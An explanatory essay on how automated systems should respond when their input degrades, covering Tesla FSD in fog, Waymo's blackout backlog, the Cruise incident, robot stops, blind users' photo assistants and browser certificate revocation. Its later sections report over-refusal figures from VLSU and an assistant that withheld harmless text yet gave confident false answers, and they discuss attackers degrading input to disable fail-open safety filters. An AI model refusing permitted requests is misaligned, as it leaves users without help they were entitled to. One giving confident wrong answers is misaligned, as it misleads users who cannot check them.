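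The level of automation determines who is responsible for the fallback. At level 2, a driver supervises constantly and must step in when something goes wrong. A level 3 system drives without constant supervision but can ask a person to take over. A level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition by itself.

J3016 sets much looser requirements for where the vehicle stops. A minimal risk condition can be a stop on the hard shoulder or in the vehicle's current lane. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, describes a four-year effort to add a minimum standard to the definition. Smith says a car arguably belongs at level 3 if it pauses in an active lane to wait for remote help where a human driver wouldn't. The term may soon become "mitigated risk condition", which Smith considers a step backwards.

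Engineers distinguish systems that stop safely after a failure from fail-operational systems, which keep working after one. A fail-operational car might have two steering motors with separate power supplies, so that it can still reach the shoulder if one fails. Duplicates protect against separate faults but not against a shared cause, so a second camera adds little when fog blocks the first one's view. Radar can still detect a vehicle ahead because its much longer waves pass through fog, although it gives a far coarser picture.

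### Tesla's late warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. In October 2024 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation into FSD crashes in poor visibility, covering an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) described the problem broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility.

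In March 2026 the regulator upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall, and extended it to 3,203,754 vehicles. The alleged defect is now more specific. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the part of FSD that should detect degraded visibility fails to detect it or warn the driver appropriately.

The file lists nine crashes, including one that killed a person. In those that NHTSA reviewed, FSD missed common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until just before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

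FSD therefore failed open in these crashes. It kept driving on its best estimate of the road, and the driver, who was supposed to take over, may not have known that anything was wrong.

Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021, and introduced the degradation detector as part of that change. It began updating the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla's analysis found that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, which implies that it would have made no difference to the other six. As of March 2026, NHTSA didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

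Tesla also said in April 2025 that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the effect of glare on its cameras. The regulator has asked for the tests behind this claim. Glare is only one of the conditions in the case, and even if the claim is right, the technique may do little about fog or dust, which block or scatter light before it reaches the camera.

In July 2026 NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests for information (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). It asked Tesla to state separately how long FSD takes to recognise poor visibility, decide whether to stay engaged, alert the driver, and hand over control. Separating these intervals is useful because an accurate detector doesn't help if the driver gets the alert half a second before impact. NHTSA also asked which conditions FSD can't recognise at all.

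In one request, NHTSA asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. In another, it asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime. A driver looking out of the windscreen can easily miss a silent yellow message, though Tesla may have had a good reason for the change, since drivers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often.

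Drivers' beliefs about FSD also matter, because drivers are expected to take over when it fails. The letter quotes Tesla's statement that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and Elon Musk's statement that it "can operate in all conditions", and asks Tesla whether these statements are accurate. A driver who believes them has less reason to watch the road in fog.

### The opposite error

A car can also brake for hazards that don't exist and risk being hit from behind. On the same day as the letter to Tesla, the regulator closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking in 695,000 Tesla vehicles. It cited a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

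Together, the two decisions suggest that needless braking has so far done much less harm than missed hazards. That would justify a detector that errs towards caution, but only up to a point. The risk from needless braking was low at the rate it occurred then, and a much more cautious detector would brake needlessly more often.

To examine this trade-off, NHTSA asks in its letter for counts of real hazards caught, real hazards missed, false alarms and correct non-alarms for every update since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility. With these counts, anyone could calculate d′ and c for each software version and see whether Tesla reduced false braking by improving the detector or only by raising its threshold.

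This evidence doesn't establish how dangerous FSD is in fog. The nine crashes were included because they fit the pattern, and calculating a crash rate requires the number of miles driven, which the regulator has also requested. A fair comparison would also need the crash rate for unassisted drivers in the same weather. There may have been more than nine crashes, because limitations in its data prevented Tesla from identifying all of them consistently.

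Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24, including those on "Radar Saves Us" and false braking. As of 5 December 2026, there were no reports of a recall over the alleged defect or of the case closing.

### Waymo and the dark traffic lights

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless taxis in the city. Many of them stopped at junctions with their hazard lights flashing, and Waymo suspended the service that evening.

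The failure was in the traffic lights, outside the cars. The cars' cameras correctly showed that the lights were dark, so sharper cameras would have made no difference. The cars were designed to treat such a junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns.

A Waymo car that is unsure what to do can ask a remote worker, who sends advice but doesn't take control. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals during that Saturday's blackout but sometimes asked for a confirmation check first. So many cars asked at once that a backlog formed, and some waited long enough to add to the congestion. The Voice of San Francisco reports that Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told city officials the cars had coped fairly well early on. The requests built up as the blackout continued into the evening.

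Each check was reasonable by itself. If a dark junction is unusual and an answer takes a minute, asking costs little and may prevent a crash. But this cost depends on how many other cars are asking. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company has 1,000 cars and 20 remote workers, and that each request takes one worker one minute:

| | Ordinary day | Blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Driving time between one car's requests | 120 minutes | 10 minutes |
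| Requests per minute if no car had to queue | 8 | 91 |
| Requests the workers can answer per minute | 20 | 20 |
| Time a car stands still per request | about 1 minute | 40 minutes |
| Cars standing still at any moment | about 8 | 800 |

In the blackout, the workers can release only 20 cars a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars is released once every 50 minutes. It drives for ten minutes and waits for 40. Doubling the number of workers would still leave 600 cars waiting at any given time.

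The time lost by asking, k in the pill-bottle calculation, has risen from one minute to 40, although no car has changed its behaviour. Unlike in a filter outage, the scale of the failure also changes the balance for each decision, because stopped cars get in each other's way and each needless stop does more harm when there are many of them. Smith noticed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis in pictures from that night, and points out that workers may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats every car as independent.

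The real backlog was much milder than the one in the table. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. Some of those cars may not have needed help, and ordinary traffic jams probably caused some of the stops. Waymo warns in a filing to the state regulator that only an expert review of each stop could show whether remote assistance was necessary.

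The effect on emergency services is harder to measure. The filing mentions two cars that first responders had to move by hand during the peak of the outage. Waymo told the regulator in January that stalled cars had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). A city supervisor showed video at a March hearing of fire engines and buses stuck behind Waymo cars. The surge that kept the cars waiting for help also delayed answers on the hotline that first responders use to reach Waymo, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority.

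### Waymo's repair and its critics

Waymo responded by having its cars request the checks less often. It had introduced them when it had far fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. After the blackout, it began giving the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that cars could cross junctions where the traffic lights were out "more decisively".

This is a sensible use of evidence. One dark signal on a street where the others are lit might mean that the car has misread the scene. During a known blackout, dark signals are expected, so they are much weaker evidence of an error. But the change also moves the cars towards failing open. They will now cross some junctions that a person would have checked first, and Waymo's account doesn't include how often those checks had prevented a mistake. The cars also need to receive information about the outage, which may be difficult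 if an earthquake takes down the mobile network.

Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that outside experts at first suspected a loss of mobile service had cut the cars off from their remote workers. Waymo later blamed the backlog. Even so, a car that depends on remote advice needs a fallback for when it can't get any.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the episode looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. He wants Waymo to hold mock disaster drills with city officials. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal regulator, argued that the blackout was foreseeable because California often loses power. She also called for regulation of remote assistance, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi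 Readiness During Crises* (2025).

The critics are right that this was foreseeable. A test with one car at one dark junction would have gone well, but a simulation of the whole fleet in a blackout could have revealed the queue. Such a test needs a limit on waiting time and a rule for what the car does then. For example, the car could treat the junction as a four-way stop if the view is clear, and otherwise turn off the road and park before the junction.

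The US Department of Transportation has since urged developers to stop driverless vehicles from interfering with police, fire engines and ambulances. Law360's *NHTSA Says AVs Must Stop Interfering With First Responders* quotes the department as calling a vehicle that can't interact safely with them "a danger to the general public".

### When pulling over is the harmful act

A car in trouble should not always get out of the way. The blackout suggests that it should, but a collision in the same city two years earlier shows how that can go wrong.

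On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet and reaching nearly 8 mph.

Cruise's November 2023 recall report to the federal regulator says the car moved the second time because its software had wrongly classified the impact as a side collision. The software was programmed to pull out of traffic after such a collision rather than stay still. An investigation that Cruise commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with technical analysis by the consultancy Exponent, found that a side camera had captured the woman's legs. The system briefly detected them but didn't classify or track them as a person.

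As with Waymo, the sensors had largely worked. The car had an image of the evidence it needed, but it misinterpreted what had happened and pulled over, a cautious manoeuvre that was wrong for the situation. Pulling over would have protected the passengers and everyone behind them after an ordinary bump from the side.

Cruise recalled 950 vehicles and changed their software so that they would stay still after this kind of collision. It estimated that before the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, road testing alone was unlikely to reveal the fault early, so developers have to look for such cases deliberately.

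The Cruise and Waymo cases complicate Smith's proposal for a stricter minimal risk condition. A rule against stopping in active lanes would have helped in the blackout, when some Waymo cars stayed where they were instead of moving. But the Cruise car should not have moved, so the rule would need an exception for any contact with a person or an unidentified object. After such contact, the car should stay still until someone has checked around and underneath it, even if it blocks the road. Collisions are rare enough that remote workers could normally respond at once, though perhaps not after an earthquake.

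### Robots that fall when the power goes

Factory safety has long relied on the emergency stop. The international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, IEC 60204-1, distinguishes three kinds of stop:

| Stop category | What happens | Effect on a two-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the motors goes off immediately | It collapses |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop, then the power goes off | It can sit or kneel first, if its controls still work |
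| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop and the power stays on | It can stand still, but has to keep balancing |

An industrial arm bolted to the floor usually has brakes that hold it in place when the power goes off, so a category 0 stop is often safe. A two-legged robot stays upright by making constant small corrections, so it falls when its power is cut. It may weigh as much as an adult and could land on the person who pressed the button. A four-legged robot is lower and more stable, but it can still slide down a staircase if it loses power.

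The gentler stops depend on sensors, motors and software that may have failed. A robot that has lost only its cameras can usually still kneel, because it balances mainly with joint sensors and a tilt sensor. If it loses those too, its best option may be to fall in the least harmful direction. Designers therefore need to consider which sensor has failed instead of relying on a single red stop button.

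Existing robot standards mostly cover machines that stay upright without power. In 2025 a working group at the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) was drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that must actively balance. Until such rules are in force, the simplest protection is to keep people out of the area where a robot could fall, but that is hardly possible in a home.

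Legged robots can also be built to keep working without reliable vision. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (2022), Miki and colleagues trained the controller of a four-legged robot on a mixture of good and bad terrain measurements. The controller learned to rely on vision when it was trustworthy, and on what the robot felt through its legs when snow or vegetation made vision misleading. The robot completed an hour-long hike in the Alps in about the time recommended for people. But a robot can feel the ground only where it has put a foot, so it can't detect a cliff edge in advance by touch.

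### Robot arms with a bad view

Many newer robots use a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. A typical robot arm has one camera overlooking the scene and another on its wrist. The robot may not see a person reaching across the table if the scene camera fails, or its own grip if the wrist camera fails.

These models can be very sensitive to what their cameras show. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) altered a widely used set of simulated tasks in seven ways, including moving the camera, changing the lighting and adding sensor noise. Success rates fell from about 95% to below 30% under some modest changes. Changes to the camera position and the robot's starting pose were among the most damaging. A high score with the usual view is therefore a poor predictor of behaviour with a different one. Moving the camera doesn't test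 how a model copes with losing it, though, because the picture stays sharp.

Success rates also don't show whether a robot fails safely. If an arm loses its camera, stopping and knocking a glass off the table both count as failing the task. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two robots each complete 20 of 100 tasks after losing a camera. Their success rates are the same even if one stops safely in 75 of its 80 failures and the other in only 10.

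A better test would cut off each camera in turn, before the task and partway through it. It would record separately how often the robot finished, stopped safely, dropped something, hit something, or kept moving without a usable image. It should also include a frozen camera, which keeps sending its last good frame. The model then receives what could be a sharp view of a room where nothing moves, so ordinary software has to catch the fault by checking when the camera captured each frame.

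Many of these models plan a short sequence of movements, often up to about a second long, and carry it out before processing another camera image. If the camera fails at the start of a sequence, the arm may finish the whole sequence without new images. A separate program can detect missing frames and slow the arm immediately, without waiting for the model.

The robot with the hot oil still needs somewhere to put the pan after it slows down. While its camera works, it can keep choosing a clear spot within reach and storing the path to it. If the picture then disappears, its joint sensors still show where its arm is, and a force sensor in the wrist can detect when the pan touches the worktop. The robot could announce what it is doing and lower the pan slowly to the last clear spot, stopping if it meets resistance too early. The stored plan is good for only a few seconds because someone might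 put a hand in that spot. The robot should therefore abandon any route that would leave it without a clear spot within reach for longer than that.

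## Who bears the cost when a system refuses poor input?

When a system refuses poor input, the burden usually falls on the person who sent it, who often has little chance of sending anything better. A sighted user can see that a photo of a pill bottle is blurred and take another, but a blind user can't see the blur, may need several attempts to fix it, and may have nobody nearby to read the label instead. If the system guesses, though, a blind user is also less likely to notice a wrong answer.

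### Who sends poor photos

The best evidence comes from VizWiz, a phone app that blind people used to send photos, usually with a question, to remote helpers. In *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) had five crowdworkers look at each of 39,181 VizWiz photos, and counted a problem if at least two workers reported it. About 51.6% of the photos had flaws such as blur, poor framing or bad lighting, and 14.8% were too poor for the workers to recognise what they showed.

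A system that refused every flawed photo would therefore refuse about half of what these users sent. People could recognise more than 70% of those flawed photos, even if every unrecognisable photo was among them. Ordinary quality-scoring programs wouldn't separate the recognisable photos from the unrecognisable ones. Chiu and colleagues tried five, and the two groups' scores overlapped heavily.

*VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018) collected answers from ten crowdworkers for each of 31,173 questions. Workers could reply "unsuitable image" if the photo was too poor or "unanswerable" if it didn't contain the answer. A blind user needs to know which reason applies, because a poor photo calls for more light or a steadier hand, while a missing answer may mean pointing the camera somewhere else.

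Photos of medicines seem to be especially poor. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which only 46% of 265 VizWiz photos of medicine packaging were legible.

These studies have no comparison group of sighted photographers, so they don't measure how much more often blind people send poor photos. There is less evidence on other groups. Whisper invented text more often for people with aphasia, who pause longer when they speak. Old phones, noisy homes and panic in an emergency probably make input worse too, but few studies measure this directly.

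### Eye screening in Thailand

A Google project in Thailand is an early case in which a cautious system's refusals burdened patients. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, so nurses in Thai clinics photograph diabetic patients' eyes. The country had about 4.5 million diabetic patients and only about 200 retina specialists, and getting a specialist's reading could take up to ten weeks. Google's system could in principle give a result in under ten minutes.

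Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used a deep learning system to assess photos of patients' eyes (*A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, 2020). The system classed a photo as "ungradable" if blur or dark areas might hide part of the eye it needed to assess. MIT Technology Review reported in April 2020 that the system rejected more than a fifth of the images, often because nurses had taken them in poor light.

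At first, an ungradable photo led to automatic referral to an eye specialist. This default was cautious, because a doctor would examine every patient the system couldn't assess, but it made some patients travel and miss work because of a badly lit photo, and worry about their sight in the meantime. NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI* also describes slow connections, rescheduled visits and nurses who discouraged patients from taking part. Refusing a photo can therefore put people off screening and leave disease undetected, which the refusal was supposed to prevent.

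The researchers changed the rule during the study. In *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, Beede (2020) explains that eye specialists began reviewing ungradable photos alongside the patient's medical records before deciding on a referral. The system still withheld its own result, but the specialist's review might spare a patient a day of travel. This was probably worthwhile for each patient, although it used specialists' time, which the system was meant to save.

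A larger Thai study, *Real time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning*, covered 7,651 patients between December 2018 and March 2020. Specialists checked every image as a safety measure. The study reports that 31.5% of patients received referrals, but this figure combines referrals for eye disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it doesn't show how many people had to travel only because of a bad photo.

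The US Food and Drug Administration has now cleared three AI systems for diabetic retinopathy screening, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy*. In a trial of 900 people, the first system detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly ruled it out in 90.7% of the others. A clinic with poor lighting would also need to know how many of its patients would leave without a result.

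### The same products in worse photos

Garg and colleagues measured what happens when a system answers despite poor input. They gave four models 1,859 VizWiz photos of household products, using only photos that at least three of five crowdworkers had been able to describe. They counted a description as correct only if it gave the right product, brand and variety.

| Model | No flaws | One flaw | Several flaws | All flawed photos |
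|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 98.5% | 82.8% | 69.4% | 74.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95.7% | 78.7% | 66.9% | 71.7% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 86.1% | 55.7% | 36.1% | 44.1% |
| Molmo 72B | 86.8% | 48.3% | 27.8% | 36.1% |

GPT-4.1 made about 17 times as many errors per photo on flawed photos as on good ones. Llama and Molmo, the two models that people can run on their own computers, lost far more accuracy, so a blind person who wants to keep photos private may have to accept many more mistakes. All four models tested are more than a year old, and newer ones may read flawed photos better.

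A developer can't remove this inequality by changing the threshold for refusal. If the system gives an answer for every photo, people who send flawed photos get many more wrong answers. If it withholds answers until its error rate is the same for everyone, those people get many more refusals. Reducing both requires a model that reads flawed photos better, or help with taking better ones.

The threshold still determines whether they get wrong answers or needless refusals. If a quarter of the answers about flawed photos are wrong, answering all of them is better than refusing only if a wrong answer is less than about three times as bad as a needless refusal. That might be true for a can of soup, but it clearly isn't for tablets. With Molmo's error rate, answering is better only if a wrong answer is less than about half as bad as a needless refusal. A system that could identify its more reliable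 answers and give only those would do better than one that always answers or always refuses.

### The case for a best guess

The main argument for guessing is that a refusal leaves the person with no help, or with help they didn't want. Garg and colleagues also surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who used AI to describe photos. About 45% said they would mostly or always rely on AI to read a medicine label, although several products warn against it. When privacy mattered most, 56% preferred AI to human help, and some said they would be embarrassed to discuss personal matters with a real person. Someone whose assistant refuses to read a prescription may have to show it to a neighbour.

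Asking users for a better photo also gives them more work. Two thirds of those who answered said taking a good photo was the hardest part of the process. Most people needed two or three photos, and nearly half said it took two to four minutes to get the information they wanted. Some had another disability that made it hard to hold the camera steady.

In the pill-bottle calculation, where 80% of retries worked, asking for another photo was worthwhile if the burden of asking was less than 0.6 times that of a needless refusal. If a blind user's retries worked only 40% of the time, that limit would fall to 0.3, and each retry would also take longer. Asking for another photo could therefore make sense for a sighted user but not for a blind one.

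However, the same survey weakens the argument for guessing when mistakes are dangerous. About 53% of respondents preferred human help when safety mattered most, compared with 44% when accuracy mattered most. For the most serious questions, many users can ask a person, which is better than relying on a guess, at least when somebody is available. The survey probably underrepresents people with fewer options, since more than 80% of respondents had a university degree.

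### Errors that users don't catch

The reply is that a confident error does most harm to people who can't check it. Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, had 20 blind and low-vision people use an app built on GPT-4o for two weeks in late 2024. The researchers then checked the app's replies to 549 follow-up questions that the photos could answer:

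| Type of question | Reply contained false information | App abstained |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 22.2% | 10.8% |
| Reading text or graphics | 34.6% | 17.9% |

The errors were often hard to notice, such as a dose of 100 mg instead of 200 mg. The app also seemed to abstain for the wrong reasons. Most of its refusals to read text were over content it treated as sensitive, such as names and addresses, but when text was unreadable, it gave a confident-sounding answer. It was also inconsistent about privacy. It read one participant a whole letter about their salary but refused to read similar details to another.

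Participants still rated the answers 3.76 out of 5 for trustworthiness. Their lowest ratings usually followed errors they discovered by acting on the answer or asking a sighted person. One asked whether a piece of cheese had blue mould, and the app's answer was no, but a friend who was there could see the mould. Another participant gradually stopped double-checking because the app had been right so often.

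Garg and colleagues found that more than half of their respondents rarely or never checked product descriptions with a sighted person. They also cite an earlier experiment in which blind participants caught only half of an object recogniser's mistakes, even after repeated attempts. One survey respondent became suspicious of a medicine only because the prescription was taking too long to finish, and then called the pharmacy.

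Users may also blame themselves for a model's mistakes. Participants in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* (2026) often blamed small errors on their own lighting or camera position. They couldn't see the photo, so they couldn't easily tell whether it was bad or the model had misread a good one. They were careful about serious risks, and one said they would always double-check a medicine. But a person who wrongly blames the photo may keep retaking it when the model can't read that kind of label.

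The case for refusing poor input is strongest when a mistake is serious and the user is unlikely to notice it in time. If an app mistakes a can of beans for soup, the user finds out on opening it, but if the app misreads a tablet's strength, the user may not find out until after taking the wrong dose. Developers should therefore be more willing to let an app guess when the user will soon notice a mistake and can correct it.

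### When a looser threshold harms somebody else

Refusing a question about a product label usually hurts the same person a wrong answer would. But loosening the refusal threshold for harmful requests helps people with innocent questions at the risk of harming somebody else.

Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues (2026), in *VLSU*, a test from Apple, measured this trade-off. VLSU contains 8,187 pairs of an image and a written request, which human annotators graded as safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline requests touch on a dangerous subject without any harmful aim, such as a question about what the mixtures in a chemistry textbook could make. The researchers gave two models instructions that stressed either harmlessness or helpfulness:

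| Model | Instruction stressed | Safe requests refused | Borderline requests refused | Unsafe requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 | Harmlessness | 34.7% | 62.4% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 | Helpfulness | 4.6% | 10.4% | 53.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Harmlessness | 12.9% | 23.4% | 71.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | Helpfulness | 22.7% | 30.7% | 57.5% |

The change in instructions made Gemini 1.5 answer 52 more of every 100 borderline requests and 37 more of every 100 unsafe ones. If a service received 100 borderline requests for each unsafe one, the change would be worthwhile if answering an unsafe request was less than about 141 times as bad as refusing a borderline one. Counting safe requests as well would favour the looser instruction further. But a change that is worthwhile on average could still be unfair if students got more help with chemistry while other people were harmed by the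 dangerous answers.

The instruction to be helpful mostly moved Gemini 1.5's threshold for refusing. In the comparison of unsafe with borderline requests, its criterion c rose from −0.82 to 0.58, while its sensitivity d′ rose only from 1.01 to 1.36. Qwen2.5-VL-32B's d′ fell from 1.28 to 0.69. With the instruction, Qwen refused more safe and borderline requests and fewer unsafe ones, so nearly everyone was worse off. Developers can't assume that telling a model to be helpful will reduce needless refusals.

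The images in VLSU were clear, and Gemini 1.5 dates from 2024, so these figures don't predict how a current model would handle a blurred photo. If blur made harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart, it would worsen the trade-off. A blank image has this effect in some models by making them worse at recognising harm.

### Saying what is legible

A system can also give a partial answer that states what it can and can't read. With the pill bottle, the assistant could read out the drug's name, say that the strength is illegible, and decline to say whether two tablets are safe.

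This partial answer addresses part of the argument for guessing. The user gets the medicine's name and knows what to ask a pharmacist or neighbour, who then needs to read only one number. But someone in pain at two in the morning still doesn't know how many tablets to take. The partial answer helps them only if it also leads them to another source, such as a readable leaflet in the box.

It also partly answers the reply, because the assistant doesn't invent the strength, but the user still can't check the name. A partial answer is safer than a guess only if the model can identify which parts it has read correctly.

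Garg and colleagues found that many incorrect descriptions of product photos were partly correct. From a blurred photo of Great Value kidney beans, Llama got the brand right but called the product tomato soup. If it had given only the brand, its answer would have been incomplete but true. Gemini described the same can as Dole strawberries in syrup, so it had no correct brand or product to keep. Garg and colleagues recommend systems that drop only the details a model gives inconsistently, but this would not remove an error that a model repeated every time, such as identifying the can as strawberries.

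The wording of the option to abstain can greatly affect how often a model uses it. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested five small models on images with reduced visibility. In fog with 7.8 metres of visibility, Qwen-2B abstained on 85% of questions when it could say that the image was too unclear, but on only 53% when the option was "I don't know". Two other models abstained about as often with either wording. Smol-2.2B chose the "too unclear" option for 96% of questions about clean images, so developers also need to test the wording on clean images.

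Some blind users want partial or hedged answers. In Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues' study, one participant wanted the app to say when it wasn't sure and then give its most probable answer. Another wanted estimates with caveats instead of silent omissions. Both also wanted advice on retaking photos, such as being told that a receipt was upside down and to turn it while keeping the phone still. The participants didn't compare a guess, a refusal and retake advice on the same photos, and all were experienced users, so the study can't establish which response blind people in general prefer.

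Advice on retaking a photo often gives blind users less than they asked for. In *Say It My Way* (2026), an assistant gave blind users generic suggestions, such as holding the camera steady or making sure the room was well lit, which often missed the main problem. Of the 47 people in Garg and colleagues' survey who commented on the photo feedback from Be My AI, the AI feature of Be My Eyes, 26 had a positive experience and 21 had a mixed or negative one. One complained that it isn't enough to call a photo bad because "you have to tell someone how to fix it". Only six of the 86 respondents felt very or extremely confident that they knew why a tool had rejected a photo.

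A useful partial answer about the blurred label would therefore say where the missing text is and how to bring it into view. For example, the assistant could ask the user to hold the phone still and turn the bottle slowly to the left until it tells them to stop. If that failed twice, it could offer to contact a sighted helper instead of asking for a third photo.

*More Than Just Access* (2026) recommends that assistants announce failures and low confidence aloud, because blind users can miss visual signs of them. It also proposes a more cautious mode for medical, financial and navigation tasks, which either the user or the context could switch on. Letting users choose makes sense when both wrong answers and refusals harm them, since they know best how much a refusal would inconvenience them. They also need to know how often the system is wrong, which blind users can't easily learn from experience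 if they miss half of its mistakes.

The same choice would be wrong for someone who asks how to hide crushed tablets in a drink. The person choosing the setting wouldn't be the one swallowing the tablets, so the developer has to decide how cautious the assistant should be.

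## What changes if someone degrades the input on purpose?

Anyone who can degrade the input channel can switch off a safety check that fails open, or use one that fails closed to deny the service to other people. An accident and an attack can therefore call for different policies even when the damaged input looks the same.

The rate of accidental breakdowns is a poor guide to the risk from deliberate ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety filter breaks down on 1 in 10,000 requests, and that 1 in 1,000 requests is harmful. If breakdowns are unrelated to what people ask, a harmful request coincides with a breakdown about once in 10 million requests, and failing open seems to do little harm. If the people who send harmful requests can cause breakdowns at will, this happens once in 1,000 requests, or 10,000 times as often. The filter would still work for about 99.9% of requests,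 so its uptime would barely change.

In the pill-bottle calculation, blur could have its own likelihood ratio, but attackers also make that ratio depend on the system's policy. If the system answers blurred requests more freely, people with harmful aims have a reason to blur their photos, and blur becomes evidence of harmful intent. If it refuses all blurred requests, that reason disappears, and most blurred photos are accidental again. A developer therefore can't rely on a ratio measured under one policy after switching to another.

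### How browsers treated a blocked check

Web browsers faced this dilemma for more than a decade. When a browser connects to a bank's website, the site presents a certificate, a signed file that links the site's name to its cryptographic key. The file is issued by an organisation called a certificate authority. If thieves steal the site's secret key, they can impersonate the bank until the certificate expires, so the authority can revoke the certificate early. The browser then has to find out that the certificate has been revoked.

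For years, when browsers connected to a site, they asked the authority that issued its certificate whether the certificate had been revoked, usually through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP). In *Revocation doesn't work* (2011), a post on his blog ImperialViolet, Google engineer Adam Langley reports what happened when he made every such check return an error. Internet Explorer 8 gave no sign of trouble. Firefox 3.6 only removed the mark it gave to sites with a higher grade of certificate. Chrome showed a small warning, which Langley expected many people to ignore.

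Langley calls this fail-open policy "soft-fail" and the fail-closed alternative, which rejects a certificate when no answer comes, "hard-fail".

Langley argued that soft-fail made the revocation check useless against the attackers it was meant to stop. Revocation matters only when an impostor can intercept a user's connection to the site, and an impostor who can do that, for example by running a fake public Wi-Fi network, can usually block the check too. ImperialViolet's *Revocation checking and Chrome's CRL* (2012) compares the check to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". An attacker near the website's own servers may be unable to block the check, but Langley thought such an attacker could get round revocation in other ways.

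The checks also had drawbacks in ordinary use. A successful check typically took about 300 milliseconds and revealed to the authority which site the visitor was opening.

### The case against refusing

Hard-fail would have stopped the impostor, but it would also have broken ordinary browsing. Hotel Wi-Fi often requires guests to log in on a secure page while blocking every other site, including the authority's server. A strict browser would reject the login page, so the guest couldn't get online. Langley also imagined an authority losing its database for six hours. Large parts of the web would go down, and sites might decide that encryption wasn't worth the risk.

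ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014) extends this argument to deliberate attacks. If every browser required a revocation response before loading a site, an attacker could take many sites offline by overwhelming one certificate authority's server. The authorities would then have to pay for much stronger defences, and Langley wasn't sure they could afford them.

The security company GRC disagreed, reporting in *Why hasn't revocation been fixed?* that it had run Firefox with hard-fail switched on since the option first appeared, without "a single problem". This suggests that accidental failures were rare on GRC's own connections. It is much weaker evidence about attacks, because attackers had little reason to target the authorities' servers while nearly all browsers ignored a missing answer.

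OCSP Must-Staple, an optional form of hard-fail, also did badly. It let a site request a certificate that browsers should accept only if the site also supplied a recent signed statement of the certificate's status. Let's Encrypt, the largest certificate authority, dropped it. Its *Ending OCSP Support in 2025* explains that few browsers ever supported Must-Staple, and that popular web-server software handled the statements in ways that risked taking sites offline.

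### Taking the check off the attacker's channel

Browser makers and certificate authorities mostly avoided the dilemma by changing when revocation information has to arrive. In 2012 Langley announced that Chrome would stop most live checks and instead receive a list of revoked certificates through its regular updates. An attacker can still block updates, but has to block all of them from the moment of revocation, instead of one check during the attack.

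Chrome's list covered only a small selection of revocations. In ImperialViolet's *Revocation still doesn't work* (2014), Langley estimated that a complete list would reach about 300 MB within five years and doubted that it was worthwhile. Mozilla later found a way to compress the data for Firefox. According to Mozilla's *CRLite*, Firefox now downloads an average of 300 kB a day, updates every 12 hours and covers all revocations in the public certificate logs. Chrome's list covers about 1% of revocations.

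The other change was to make certificates expire sooner, which Langley had proposed in 2011. Someone who steals the key to a six-day certificate can use it for at most six days, even if news of the theft never reaches a browser. The authority revokes such a certificate by not renewing it.

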